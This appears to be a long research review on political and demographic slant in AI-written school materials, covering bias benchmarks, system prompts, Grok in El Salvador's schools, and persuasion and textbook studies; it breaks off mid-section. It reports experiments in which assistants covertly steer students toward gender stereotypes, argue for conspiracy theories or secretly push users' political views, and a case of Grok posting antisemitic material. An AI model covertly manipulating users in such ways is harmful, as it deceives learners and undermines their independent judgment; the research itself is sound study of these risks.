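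Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The top three are too close to rank. Llama 4's low score is less reliable than it looks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round on 250 prompts, graded by GPT-5, and the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the request asked.

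OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different method, in which a version of GPT-5 rates single answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the test covers five faults, including personal political opinions, refusals and "asymmetric coverage", which is the closest to slant in a handout. OpenAI's summary of the results, repeated in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, says the models were near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted requests and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models.

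This is fairly reassuring, because most teachers' requests are neutral. But the earlier models in OpenAI's comparison included GPT-4o, whose default summaries shifted readers' views in Shu's experiment. It therefore seems that a model can score near zero and still lean enough to influence readers. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show political bias, but most of what ChatGPT is asked has nothing to do with politics. If one request in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the answers to those requests could be biased.

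Anthropic's paired requests have a different gap, because a model could argue both sides of the Seattle strike well enough to score 100% and still lean one way when a teacher just asks for a page about the strike. Older tests had models fill in political quizzes or play characters with set opinions. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid such role-play because it can create artificial effects, and test models topic by topic instead.

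Thilo Hagendorff argues that a left-wing lean is inevitable because right-wing ideologies can conflict with the aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless, according to The Register's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*. The high scores don't disprove this, since they measure how a model treats each side on request. But a lean that varies with the developer's instructions is at least partly the developer's choice.

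All five developers in Anthropic's comparison are American, and the scores provide little evidence about slant in a Spanish-language lesson on the Salvadoran civil war. Models from other countries may lean differently, partly because their governments require it. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Slant also varies with language, and Wright and colleagues used only English requests when they found a tilt toward English Wikipedia.

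### Who can set the slant

A chatbot usually receives hidden standing instructions, called the system prompt, before a teacher's request. Whoever writes these instructions can change the slant of every answer without retraining the model. Fortune reports that Anthropic uses them to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Shu and colleagues describe how xAI's Grok posted racist and antisemitic material after a change in its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. That slant was obvious, but the slant from an instruction to open each history lesson with the employers' point of view would be much harder to notice.

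Companies that sell teaching tools to schools can also choose the sources those tools use. Anthropic's Claude for Teachers draws on Illustrative Mathematics and the science curriculum OpenSciEd, a company representative told Education Week (2026). This is probably an improvement for fractions, since unaided models wrote such a narrow range of problems. In history, the same design would let the vendor decide whose account of a war the lesson starts from.

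Schools and teachers have always made such choices. Tanishia Lavette Williams, a former principal, studied hundreds of lesson plans from several schools and found that most lessons rarely offered more than one dominant voice. Model-written lessons continue this pattern. In an opinion column for The Hechinger Report, Williams argues that a model asked for a unit on the civil rights movement will offer a few lines on Martin Luther King Jr. and hardly a word about Ella Baker or Fannie Lou Hamer. She also criticizes a private school in Manhattan that teaches core subjects with AI in two hours a day and deliberately avoids politically controversial issues. Her column doesn't include a count of lessons, but it fits what Trust and colleagues found in civics plans.

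Governments can act on a larger scale. The American executive order "Preventing Woke AI" calls for models that are ideologically neutral, as the administration defines neutrality. Other governments are buying tools for whole school systems. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) reports that a Microsoft deal in the United Arab Emirates will bring AI tools and training to over 200,000 educators and students, and that a company in Kazakhstan arranged ChatGPT Edu for 165,000 educators.

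### Grok in El Salvador's schools

The most ambitious agreement so far is El Salvador's. xAI (2025) announced in December that it would put Grok into more than 5,000 public schools over two years and reach over a million students. The company and the government plan to develop the tutoring system together and align it with the national curriculum. President Nayib Bukele's government was already using school policy to settle a cultural dispute, with an education reform that bans "inclusive language", according to *El Salvador to use Elon Musk's Grok in public education*. The same article reports that Grok was under investigation in France at the time over alleged Holocaust denial.

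Much less is known about what pupils actually use. *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) reports that the wider reform began with ten schools in 2024 and puts its target at about 500,000 students, half of xAI's figure. Bukele says a pilot ran in 171 schools for a little over a year, has since spread to more than 1,000 and will reach every public school within 18 months (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). The tutor sets exercises, answers questions and repeats explanations at the pupil's level. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) names Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as the partners developing the tools, but does not specify which partner supplies what.

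In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a school-level version of the international test. Bukele says their results in reading, mathematics and science were comparable with the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports that he also said the schools were not a random sample. They had good infrastructure, internet access and communities willing to try the new model, and he accepted that this affects the results. The reform also included teacher training and new materials. The pilot began before xAI's announcement, so Grok can have contributed for about six months at most, unless schools were already using it.

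The government has the means to slant the tutor, but there is no public evidence that it has. A test of reading, mathematics and science can't show what pupils believe about their president or the civil war, and neither xAI nor the government appears to have published the tutor's instructions. A government that writes or approves textbooks has similar power, but a parent or journalist can buy a textbook and read it. Officials could change a tutor's instructions overnight, and no one outside would see more than scattered conversations.

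### Different explanations for different pupils

Slant can also vary with the reader. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told models that they were teaching a particular kind of student, such as a low-income or physically disabled one, and asked for an explanation suited to that student's "experience and prior knowledge". They tested nine models, most fully GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and covered 27 characteristics, including race, religion, sex, income and disability. In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations at different levels. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated its grade level using formulas based on features such as sentence and word length.

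When writing their own explanations, all three main models adjusted the complexity of the text in line with stereotypes about disability, income and national origin. When they chose from existing texts, the pattern often reversed. For example, GPT-4o picked harder texts for disabled students than for others. Both patterns are failures if the demographic label gives no information about what the pupil knows. Differences were greatest for income and disability and smallest for race and sex.

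GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student in terms of swapping apples for oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It explained plumbing to a Christian student as a way to look after God's resources. All the models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, even though the requests were in English.

The paper defines each score as a pupil group's distance from the average of related groups, divided by the spread among those groups. The scores would therefore stay the same if every gap were ten times as wide. They show which pupils get simpler text, but not whether the difference is a month of schooling or five years.

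The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are from 2024, and it is unclear whether current ones still do this. The researchers also told the model almost nothing about the pupil except the label, whereas a real tutor soon sees the pupil's work. Still, a teacher who adds "my students are from low-income families" to a request gives a model much the same cue. Rich and poor pupils would then learn different things about exchange rates, which is the reverse of homogenization between groups. Some of this tailoring is sensible teaching, since familiar examples help people learn. It becomes slant when one group's materials always leave out the parts of the subject that the model treats as not for them.

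### From the assistant into the student's essay

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether gender stereotypes from an AI writing assistant end up in students' writing. Each of 123 undergraduates read a short profile of an imaginary student and wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for that student. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. A random third of the undergraduates wrote without AI. Another third used a version of Llama 3.3 instructed to avoid gender stereotypes, and the rest used the same model instructed to steer men and women toward stereotypical jobs without mentioning it. Participants with an assistant had to send it at least three requests, but they wrote the final text themselves.

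A program classified each sentence as agentic (about goals, independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation). The researchers also checked whether more than 60% of American workers in the recommended job share the subject's gender.

| Assistance | Agentic sentences, male profile | Agentic sentences, female profile | Gap in points | Job fits the gender stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
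| None | 75% | 63% | 12 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 3 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 24 | 71% |

The biased assistant doubled the gap in agency between essays about men and essays about women, compared with what students wrote on their own. The entire increase came from making the essays about women less agentic. Students recommended a typically female job for 70% of the women when they used the biased assistant, compared with 15% when they used the neutral one. The gap was 34 points in essays the biased model wrote alone, so the students' essays showed a milder but recognizably similar bias.

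Hossain and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that a well-configured assistant may reduce stereotyping. The neutral assistant produced the smallest gap, but mainly because essays about men became less agentic. Neither its agentic scores for women nor its rate of stereotypical jobs differed significantly from those of students working alone. Students with the neutral assistant also recommended typically male jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. Treating both sexes alike avoids one stereotype, but it still means that most people are not recommended jobs like nursing and teaching.

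This slant was heavy and came from a prompt. An earlier experiment on German peer reviews found no transfer of gender bias, probably because its assistant had no measurable bias to pass on. Like other writing done with a model's help, the essays are also weak evidence of what the students believed. Nobody asked them a week later, without the assistant, what careers they thought suited women. At Middlebury, the model's wording had disappeared from students' essays within a week.

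More worryingly, none of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported any unusual suggestions. On average, they rated its influence on their career recommendations at 3.5 out of 5, slightly below the 3.7 from students who used the neutral one.

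## Why learners defer to model-written text

The students who adopted the biased assistant's slant probably never decided that it knew better than they did. A text can change what a reader believes through its reasons, its style or its authority, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

A class of twelve-year-olds might read on a one-page worksheet that the wood in a tree comes from air and water, when many of them would have guessed soil. One pupil may accept this because of the reasons given, such as Jan Baptist van Helmont's experiment in the 1600s, in which a willow gained about 74 kilograms in five years while the soil in its tub lost about 60 grams. Another may accept it because of how it is written, in short sentences with exact figures and no "perhaps". A third may believe it because the teacher handed out the worksheet, which gives it authority.

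An epistemic authority is a source whose word a person accepts without weighing the reasons for it. In this strict sense, only standing is authority, and a pupil who follows the willow argument isn't deferring to anyone. In practice the routes overlap, since the two weights that are evidence to a pupil who follows the argument can simply impress one who doesn't. But the routes lead to different predictions. Telling pupils that a model wrote a worksheet should change what they believe if they believe it because of its standing, but should make little difference if they believe it because of its reasons or manner.

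### When it makes sense to defer

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people who thought for themselves about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, without having the evidence, and no one has time to collect the evidence for every such belief. A layperson can still have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons. But that reason concerns the expert's training and inquiry, and is not further evidence for the claim itself. A chain of trust is therefore sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence.

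Hardwig allowed that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the answer, lying or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument directly.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the view that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons rather than adding to them, which she calls pre-emption. She considers it justified when people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a related condition, that the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it.

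A learner might do better by replacing her own view with a teacher's than by adding the teacher's view to her own. Suppose a pupil answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a teacher answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the teacher will be right in six out of seven of those. A pupil who always adopts the teacher's answer scores 90%, while one who keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements scores 75%.

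The calculation assumes that the pupil cannot tell which disagreements she is right about. This stops being true as she learns the subject, and pre-emption starts to look like a mistake. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises the related objection that the thesis goes wrong when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a pupil has worked through the willow experiment and ruled out the soil, and her teacher then tells her the same thing. Under pre-emption, she should replace her argument with "my teacher thinks so", which would leave her with the same belief but a weaker basis for it.

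Under pre-emption, a pupil can remember her own argument but must give it no weight, so she can't use it to catch a mistake. The students in Munich who had correctly written 0.3021 euros would have had to give up their answer when the model marked it wrong. Pre-emption is a reasonable policy for a pupil's first week with a topic, but a poor one by the end of the course.

### Whether a model can be an authority

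Zagzebski says that even an object such as a GPS can be authoritative for someone if following it brings the person closer to the truth. She thinks people can have a stronger kind of authority because it involves trust between the two parties. Here she largely agrees with McMyler, whose *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* treats authority as a relation between persons.

A twelve-year-old can probably rely on a good current model for most school science, much as a driver relies on a GPS. But drivers soon find out when a GPS is wrong, because the road isn't there. Pupils have no such check on a worksheet about the causes of a war, so they have to rely on someone else, usually the school, to assure them that it is reliable.

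Hardwig's standard is harder to meet, because his experts have carried out a long and systematic inquiry. A model learns from the writing of many such people, but a reader usually can't tell whose inquiry, if anyone's, supports a particular sentence. Pupils trust the willow worksheet because it comes from their school, and that trust is equally reasonable whether or not the teacher has checked it. If the teacher has, the trust rests on someone who knows, and it hardly matters who or what wrote the worksheet. But when a teacher hands it out unread, the pupils may be trusting a text that no knowledgeable person has vouched for.

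A chatbot that a pupil uses alone at home has little of the school's authority, so a pupil who defers to it must be deferring to the model itself. Some learners in Li's experiment assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did.

### One worksheet, three labels

A school could hand out the willow worksheet in three versions, one unsigned, one with the teacher's name, and one headed "Written by AI". No experiment seems to have done exactly this, but several come close to testing parts of it.

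The unsigned version carries the school's authority simply because it is used in class. Pupils presumably treat it like a textbook page and rarely check who wrote it. The teacher's signature gives pupils someone to question, but it gives them a better reason to believe the page only if the teacher has read it. The signature could also backfire. Kirschner asks why students should invest themselves in materials that their teacher hasn't really thought through. This is opinion, but it is consistent with the Turkish trial, in which pupils whose teachers had an AI assistant found their courses less important.

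In *Student Reactions to AI-Replicant Professor in an Econ101 Teaching Video*, Rosa García showed 97 first-year economics and business students a video in which an AI copy of their professor delivered a script written with ChatGPT. Students who knew AI was used valued the video less than those who didn't.

Learners may value a lesson less without believing it less. Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to make four short videos for a management course and compared them with human-made videos on the same subjects in a study of 447 participants. Students enjoyed the AI videos less but learned the same amount, Netland writes in *When AI took over my teaching videos, students enjoyed them less*. Karell's readers likewise remembered as much from a model's summary when they knew a model had written it.

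Labeling material as model-written therefore seems to lower people's opinion of it without much changing what they learn from it, as one would expect if people defer mainly because of the reasons a text gives and how it is written. But the participants were adults, and most were learning facts they had no reason to dispute. In a classroom, the teacher has also chosen to hand out the labeled worksheet, so it would still have much of the school's authority behind it.

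### Detail and confidence

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* offers the best test of whether the way a response is written affects belief. Its 304 American participants rated each claim from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the AI's response. The researchers had a model write the responses in six versions, which varied in detail and confidence. Some gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("might", "it is not clear"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

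More detailed responses moved people's ratings about 3.7 points further toward the AI's side and more than doubled the odds that they would change sides. Neutral responses moved ratings the most, by 15.6 points on average, followed by emphatic ones at 13.2 and hedged ones at 10.6. Compared with hedging, a neutral tone also roughly doubled the odds of changing sides, while an emphatic tone didn't significantly increase them.

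The researchers also noticed that the model hedged only when asked, so its ordinary style was the most persuasive of the three. A teacher who asks for a worksheet without mentioning tone will probably get that style too, including for claims that historians or scientists still dispute. But the hedged responses still had about two-thirds of the effect of the neutral ones, so adding "perhaps" to a handout would weaken its influence only somewhat.

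Detail can add evidence as well as change the manner of a response, because a second source can give readers another reason to believe a claim. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so people who trusted its detailed responses were right to do so. The share of claims they judged correctly rose from 63% to 80%.

A detailed explanation can also persuade people when the answer is doubtful. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to judge whether news articles leaned left, center or right, then showed them GPT-4's verdict with a brief or a detailed explanation. The odds of people changing their judgment were about three times as high with the detailed explanation. People also became more confident whether or not GPT-4's verdict matched the publisher's usual rating, which is a rough guide to the leaning of any single article.

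An incorrect explanation can harm learning even when the answer is correct. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people learn to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Those who received correct answers with incorrect explanations from an AI were worse at the task when they later did it alone. They had learned the faulty reasoning and applied it to new buildings. Deferring only to the AI's answers would not have harmed them, since those were correct.

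### A warning that worked and one that didn't

If learners defer partly because they think a model is neutral, a warning that it is biased should weaken its influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT argued against that belief while remaining truthful.

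Before the conversation, a randomly chosen quarter of participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that models can have biases, in no particular direction, and that AI companies try to correct them. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. Half of this last group saw a stronger version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

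| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against your party, lighter version | 0.93 | 23% |
| Biased against your party, stronger version | 0.86 | 28% |

The stronger warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. Both party warnings had significantly more effect than the message about bias in general. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more than the others, and were no more dismissive.

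This fits Hardwig's exception for biased experts, but it isn't a clear success for critical thinking. ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus, so people who were warned kept more of their misconceptions. Nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect also remained despite the warning. Some people must have disbelieved the warning, but much of ChatGPT's influence apparently didn't depend on its seeming neutral.

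A warning had no such effect in experiments on autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a sentence. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, then at Cornell University, had people write about disputed issues with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardized tests in schools and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The two experiments had 2,582 participants, whose attitudes had moved toward the assistant's side when they were surveyed afterwards.

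PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift in attitudes of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggested text. Most participants were unaware of the bias. The abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, adds that the suggestions had more influence than similar text that people merely read. The researchers tried warning people about the bias before they wrote and telling them about it afterwards, but "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American.

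The difference is likely due in part to how specific the warnings were. A Republican who hears that ChatGPT favors Democratic sources knows which claims to doubt and has a motive to doubt them. Someone who hears only that an assistant is biased, or should be used carefully, has to work out which way it leans. The weaker effect of DiGiuseppe and Robison's general message supports this explanation.

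The task probably matters too. In a conversation, ChatGPT's claims appear as someone else's argument, which a suspicious reader can answer. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence, and the writer may follow its line of thought without asking whether to believe it. If so, distrusting the source would not undo the resulting belief, because the belief never depended on trust. The two studies also differed in their topics, participants and measures, so we would need an experiment that gave both warnings in both settings to tell these explanations apart.

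For schools, this suggests that a "Written by AI" label is weak protection against slant, because it resembles the general message. A warning such as "This tool tends to favor the strikers" would be more useful, but it could also lead some pupils to reject true statements about the strike. Worksheets that ask pupils to complete a sentence, such as "The strike failed because ...", might work a little like autocomplete, but this is speculation, since the Cornell experiments did not use worksheets.

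Warnings can have odd effects on children as well. When Nagashima and colleagues warned 12- and 13-year-olds that the cartoon fox in their math program could make mistakes, the pupils asked it for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 among those told only to read its messages carefully. All the hints were correct, because the researchers had written them in advance, and the two groups made errors at about the same rate. The warning may have made the pupils less sure of themselves. The trial didn't compare their trust in the fox with their trust in a teacher, so it can't show whether children treat a machine as an authority in its own right.

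### AI against human persuaders

When used to persuade, a model can now outperform expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

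The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it gave more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over the debaters, who had since had extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

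These were deliberate attempts to persuade adults, which lessons usually are not. Worksheets also have a fixed length. If a page has room for a dozen claims, a model can't overwhelm the reader with 37, so there is little reason to expect a model-written page to persuade more than a well-written human one. A chatbot tutor that answers every question with 300 words is closer to the experiment. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed), and pupils are usually among the less informed.

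### How much learners resist

People don't always accept what a model tells them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people kept exactly the same rating after 22% of AI responses and moved away from the AI's side after 19%. Some of those who moved away had misread which side the AI was on, and the figure falls to 12% when measured against the side they thought it took. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI trained for the task. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. Under pre-emption, where the AI's judgment replaces their own, people who thought the AI was better at the task would have changed their answer every time.

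So most adults give some weight to a model's claims and some to their own view. They are worse at doubting the claims that deserve it. The near-zero correlation in Hackenburg's experiments suggests this, as does the fact that Li's learners reported only about 15% of the chatbot's errors.

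## How long beliefs taught at school last

Most of the experiments described so far asked people for their opinions within minutes of reading a text or finishing a chat. Shu and colleagues' readers, for example, moved 0.14 standard deviations toward GPT-4o's latent slant, but they answered straight after each summary, before they had time to think it over, talk to someone who disagreed, or forget it. Their answers are consistent with a shift that fades within days, but also with one that years of similar reading would turn into a settled conviction.

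### Decay, persistence and accumulation

An effect decays if it shrinks after the reading stops, and its persistence is the share that remains at some later date. An effect accumulates if its total grows as the readings repeat. A pupil who learns in one lesson that wood comes from air and water, and remembers it, gains little from hearing it ten more times, so the effect persists without accumulating. An effect that decays can still accumulate if each new reading arrives before the effect of the last one has worn off.

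Write d for the effect of one reading and r for the share of it that survives until the next. If every reading adds the same amount, the total just after the nth reading is

d(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose a pupil reads 40 texts with the same slant while at school, and d is 0.14, as in Shu's experiment.

| Share that survives until the next reading (r) | Total effect after 40 readings, in standard deviations |
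|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 1.38 |
| 100% | 5.60 |

An experiment with one reading and one immediate measurement estimates d but not r, so the total could be anywhere in a fortyfold range.

The bottom row comes from simple multiplication and can't be right. Forty shifts of that size would take the average opinion in Shu's experiment from 3.47 to 7.47 on a scale that ends at 5.

Even if the effects of reading didn't fade, later readings should move readers less than the first, because each one leaves less distance between them and the text's position. If that distance starts at half a standard deviation, a first reading that moves readers by 0.14 standard deviations covers 28% of it. If each later reading covers 28% of what remains, the second adds 0.10 and the third adds 0.07, and the total never exceeds 0.5 however many readings follow.

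### New politics textbooks in China

The ideal way to measure the effect of years of slanted materials would be to assign children to different textbooks at random and question them as adults. The closest substitute is to compare students in places where a government changed the textbooks at different times. China's provinces adopted a new high school curriculum one after another between 2004 and 2010, which makes this comparison possible. The government openly intended the new politics textbooks to shape students' beliefs. The head of the committee that rewrote them predicted that they would "influence an entire generation of young people".

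*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined whether new politics textbooks in China changed students' political views. The new books based the government's authority on the rule of law, distinguished "orderly" from "disorderly" political participation, and described unregulated markets as a cause of waste and instability. They used "democracy" 282 times, up from 11 in the old books, while mentions of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67.

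The researchers compared students of different ages within each province. Hunan, for example, introduced the new books for students who started high school in 2007, and Hubei for those who started in 2009. Students who started in 2006 used the old books in both provinces, but those who started in 2008 used the new books in Hunan and the old ones in Hubei. If trust in officials rose by 0.3 between those two year groups in Hunan and by 0.1 in Hubei, the researchers would attribute the difference of 0.2 to the books. Permanent differences between the provinces cancel out, as do changes that affected young people everywhere.

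Something else in Hunan could still have affected students who started in 2007 but not those a year older, though few events seem likely to have done so. The researchers also found almost no sign that attitudes were changing before the switch, and students reported no significant change in how their teachers taught.

In spring 2013, the researchers invited every undergraduate at Peking University to take an online survey, and nearly 2,000 (18.6%) did. These students had left school roughly one to four years earlier. Around 94% correctly identified the cover of the politics textbook assigned to their province and year.

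The table gives the effect of the new books in standard deviations. Positive numbers are changes in the direction the government wanted, except in the last row, which is a check on the method.

| Belief | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | 0.09 |
| Officials are civic-minded and bribery is rare | +0.16 | 0.07 |
| China is democratic | +0.21 | 0.07 |
| Doubts about unconstrained democracy | +0.16 | 0.09 |
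| Doubts about free markets | +0.19 | 0.09 |
| Minorities share a Chinese identity | +0.06 | 0.08 |
| Feeling Chinese more than a world citizen | +0.07 | 0.11 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Trust in banks, charities and people in general | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The new books shifted students' views of government, democracy and markets by between a sixth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Under the old books, about 36 in 100 students would have preferred a market economy to any other system, and the new books changed the minds of about 9 of those 36. Cantoni and colleagues call the share of such students who changed their minds, here 24%, the persuasion rate. Its median across all their questions was 8%, while an earlier study put the rate for the American channel Fox News at 3 to 8%. The effects were about as large for students who had studied the new books longest ago, so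 they apparently faded little over a few years.

Students' sense of identity hardly changed, even though mentions of "Chinese ethnic group" rose from 1 to 100 and of "homeland" from 1 to 51. Repetition alone evidently doesn't guarantee an effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out one as large as the effect on views about bribery. If students' concern for the environment changed at all, it fell, although the books were meant to raise it. The books said little about the environment, and students may have seen protecting it as a threat to economic growth.

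Students may have learned what to say without believing it, though the questions looked nothing like exam questions. Also, 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, which doesn't suggest much fear of giving the wrong answer. A bigger concern is that some results weakened when the researchers allowed for similarities among all the students from the same province. The p-value for trust in officials rose from 0.006 to 0.06, and among the beliefs in the table, only the results on bribery and on whether China is democratic stayed below 0.05. The researchers conclude that this makes no difference to their findings, which is generous. The evidence is convincing for the general pattern but not for the exact size of the effects.

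### Evolution in American schools

An authoritarian state with a national exam is an unusual case. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) applied a similar method to American states that expanded or cut the coverage of evolution in their science standards. According to Arold's slides on the study, the timing of these reforms depended on accidents such as election dates and school board members' terms. Neighboring year groups in the same state therefore learned different amounts about evolution for reasons unrelated to their own views.

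Students with fuller coverage of evolution knew more about it by the end of high school, and more of them accepted it as adults. In a summary for the journal Education Next (2022), Arold estimates that comprehensive coverage, compared with none, raises adult approval of evolution by 33 percentage points. He calls this a 57% jump, which implies a rise from about 58% to 91%. He also estimates that comprehensive coverage raises the chance of working in the life sciences by 23%, which is only 4 more people in 10,000 because so few work in the field.

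This effect is far larger than any in China, but it is the difference between the two extremes, and few states moved the whole way from one to the other. Teaching evolution also differs from slanting a lesson because the evidence for evolution is strong. A pupil who understands natural selection can use it to make sense of new facts for years, but a sympathetic account of a strike provides no comparable tool.

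The reforms did not make people less religious or change their politics. Similarly, the Chinese books raised trust in officials but not in banks or charities. In both countries, teaching changed the beliefs it addressed but not most related ones. The opinions that changed in Shu's result were related ones, such as when strikes are appropriate in general. If those readers' beliefs follow the same pattern as beliefs taught at school, their view of the 1919 strike would outlast their new view of strikes in general.

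Schools can also produce the opposite of what they intend. Cantoni and colleagues cite Vasiliki Fouka's finding that this happened with American policies meant to assimilate German-Americans in the early 20th century, including bans on teaching in German after the First World War. A ban is cruder than a slanted textbook, and these bans attacked something that the children's families valued and could defend at home. Most families have less to object to in a textbook that makes officials sound trustworthy. Still, researchers and journals may be less interested in a curriculum that changed nothing than in one that worked, so the published studies probably overstate what curricula usually achieve.

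### How long the effect of one AI conversation lasts

The best-known evidence that AI can have a lasting effect on beliefs comes from experiments in which participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and a model answers with evidence against it. In the original 2024 experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found large drops in belief, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15, and the drop had not shrunk two months later.

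Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the immediate result with 2,193 people and tested possible causes by removing them one at a time. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, and when they read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a misconception with a worksheet, since a worksheet can also present facts.

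*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports a later experiment, which tested conversations about the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist. About a month afterward, participants answered questions about different beliefs. They scored 3.3 points lower than a control group on conspiracy beliefs in general, an effect size of 0.14 that was barely significant (p = 0.044). Here too, related beliefs changed much less than the one discussed. About 12% of each person's original change carried over to beliefs about a later shooting connected with the Latter-day Saints church, and 19% to other popular conspiracy theories.

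Political opinions can also stay changed for weeks. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations that argued against people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days. Arguing for their views did not make them more confident. If the same holds for worksheets, a slant that matches what a class already thinks may do little to strengthen those beliefs.

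A belief that lasts a few weeks can still change later, as people meet other sources. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants' belief rose substantially, but later corrections reversed the increase. A slanted handout might therefore do little lasting harm if students get a better one a month later.

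### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The people in these studies each had one concentrated conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the only large test of a weak slant over many weeks, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

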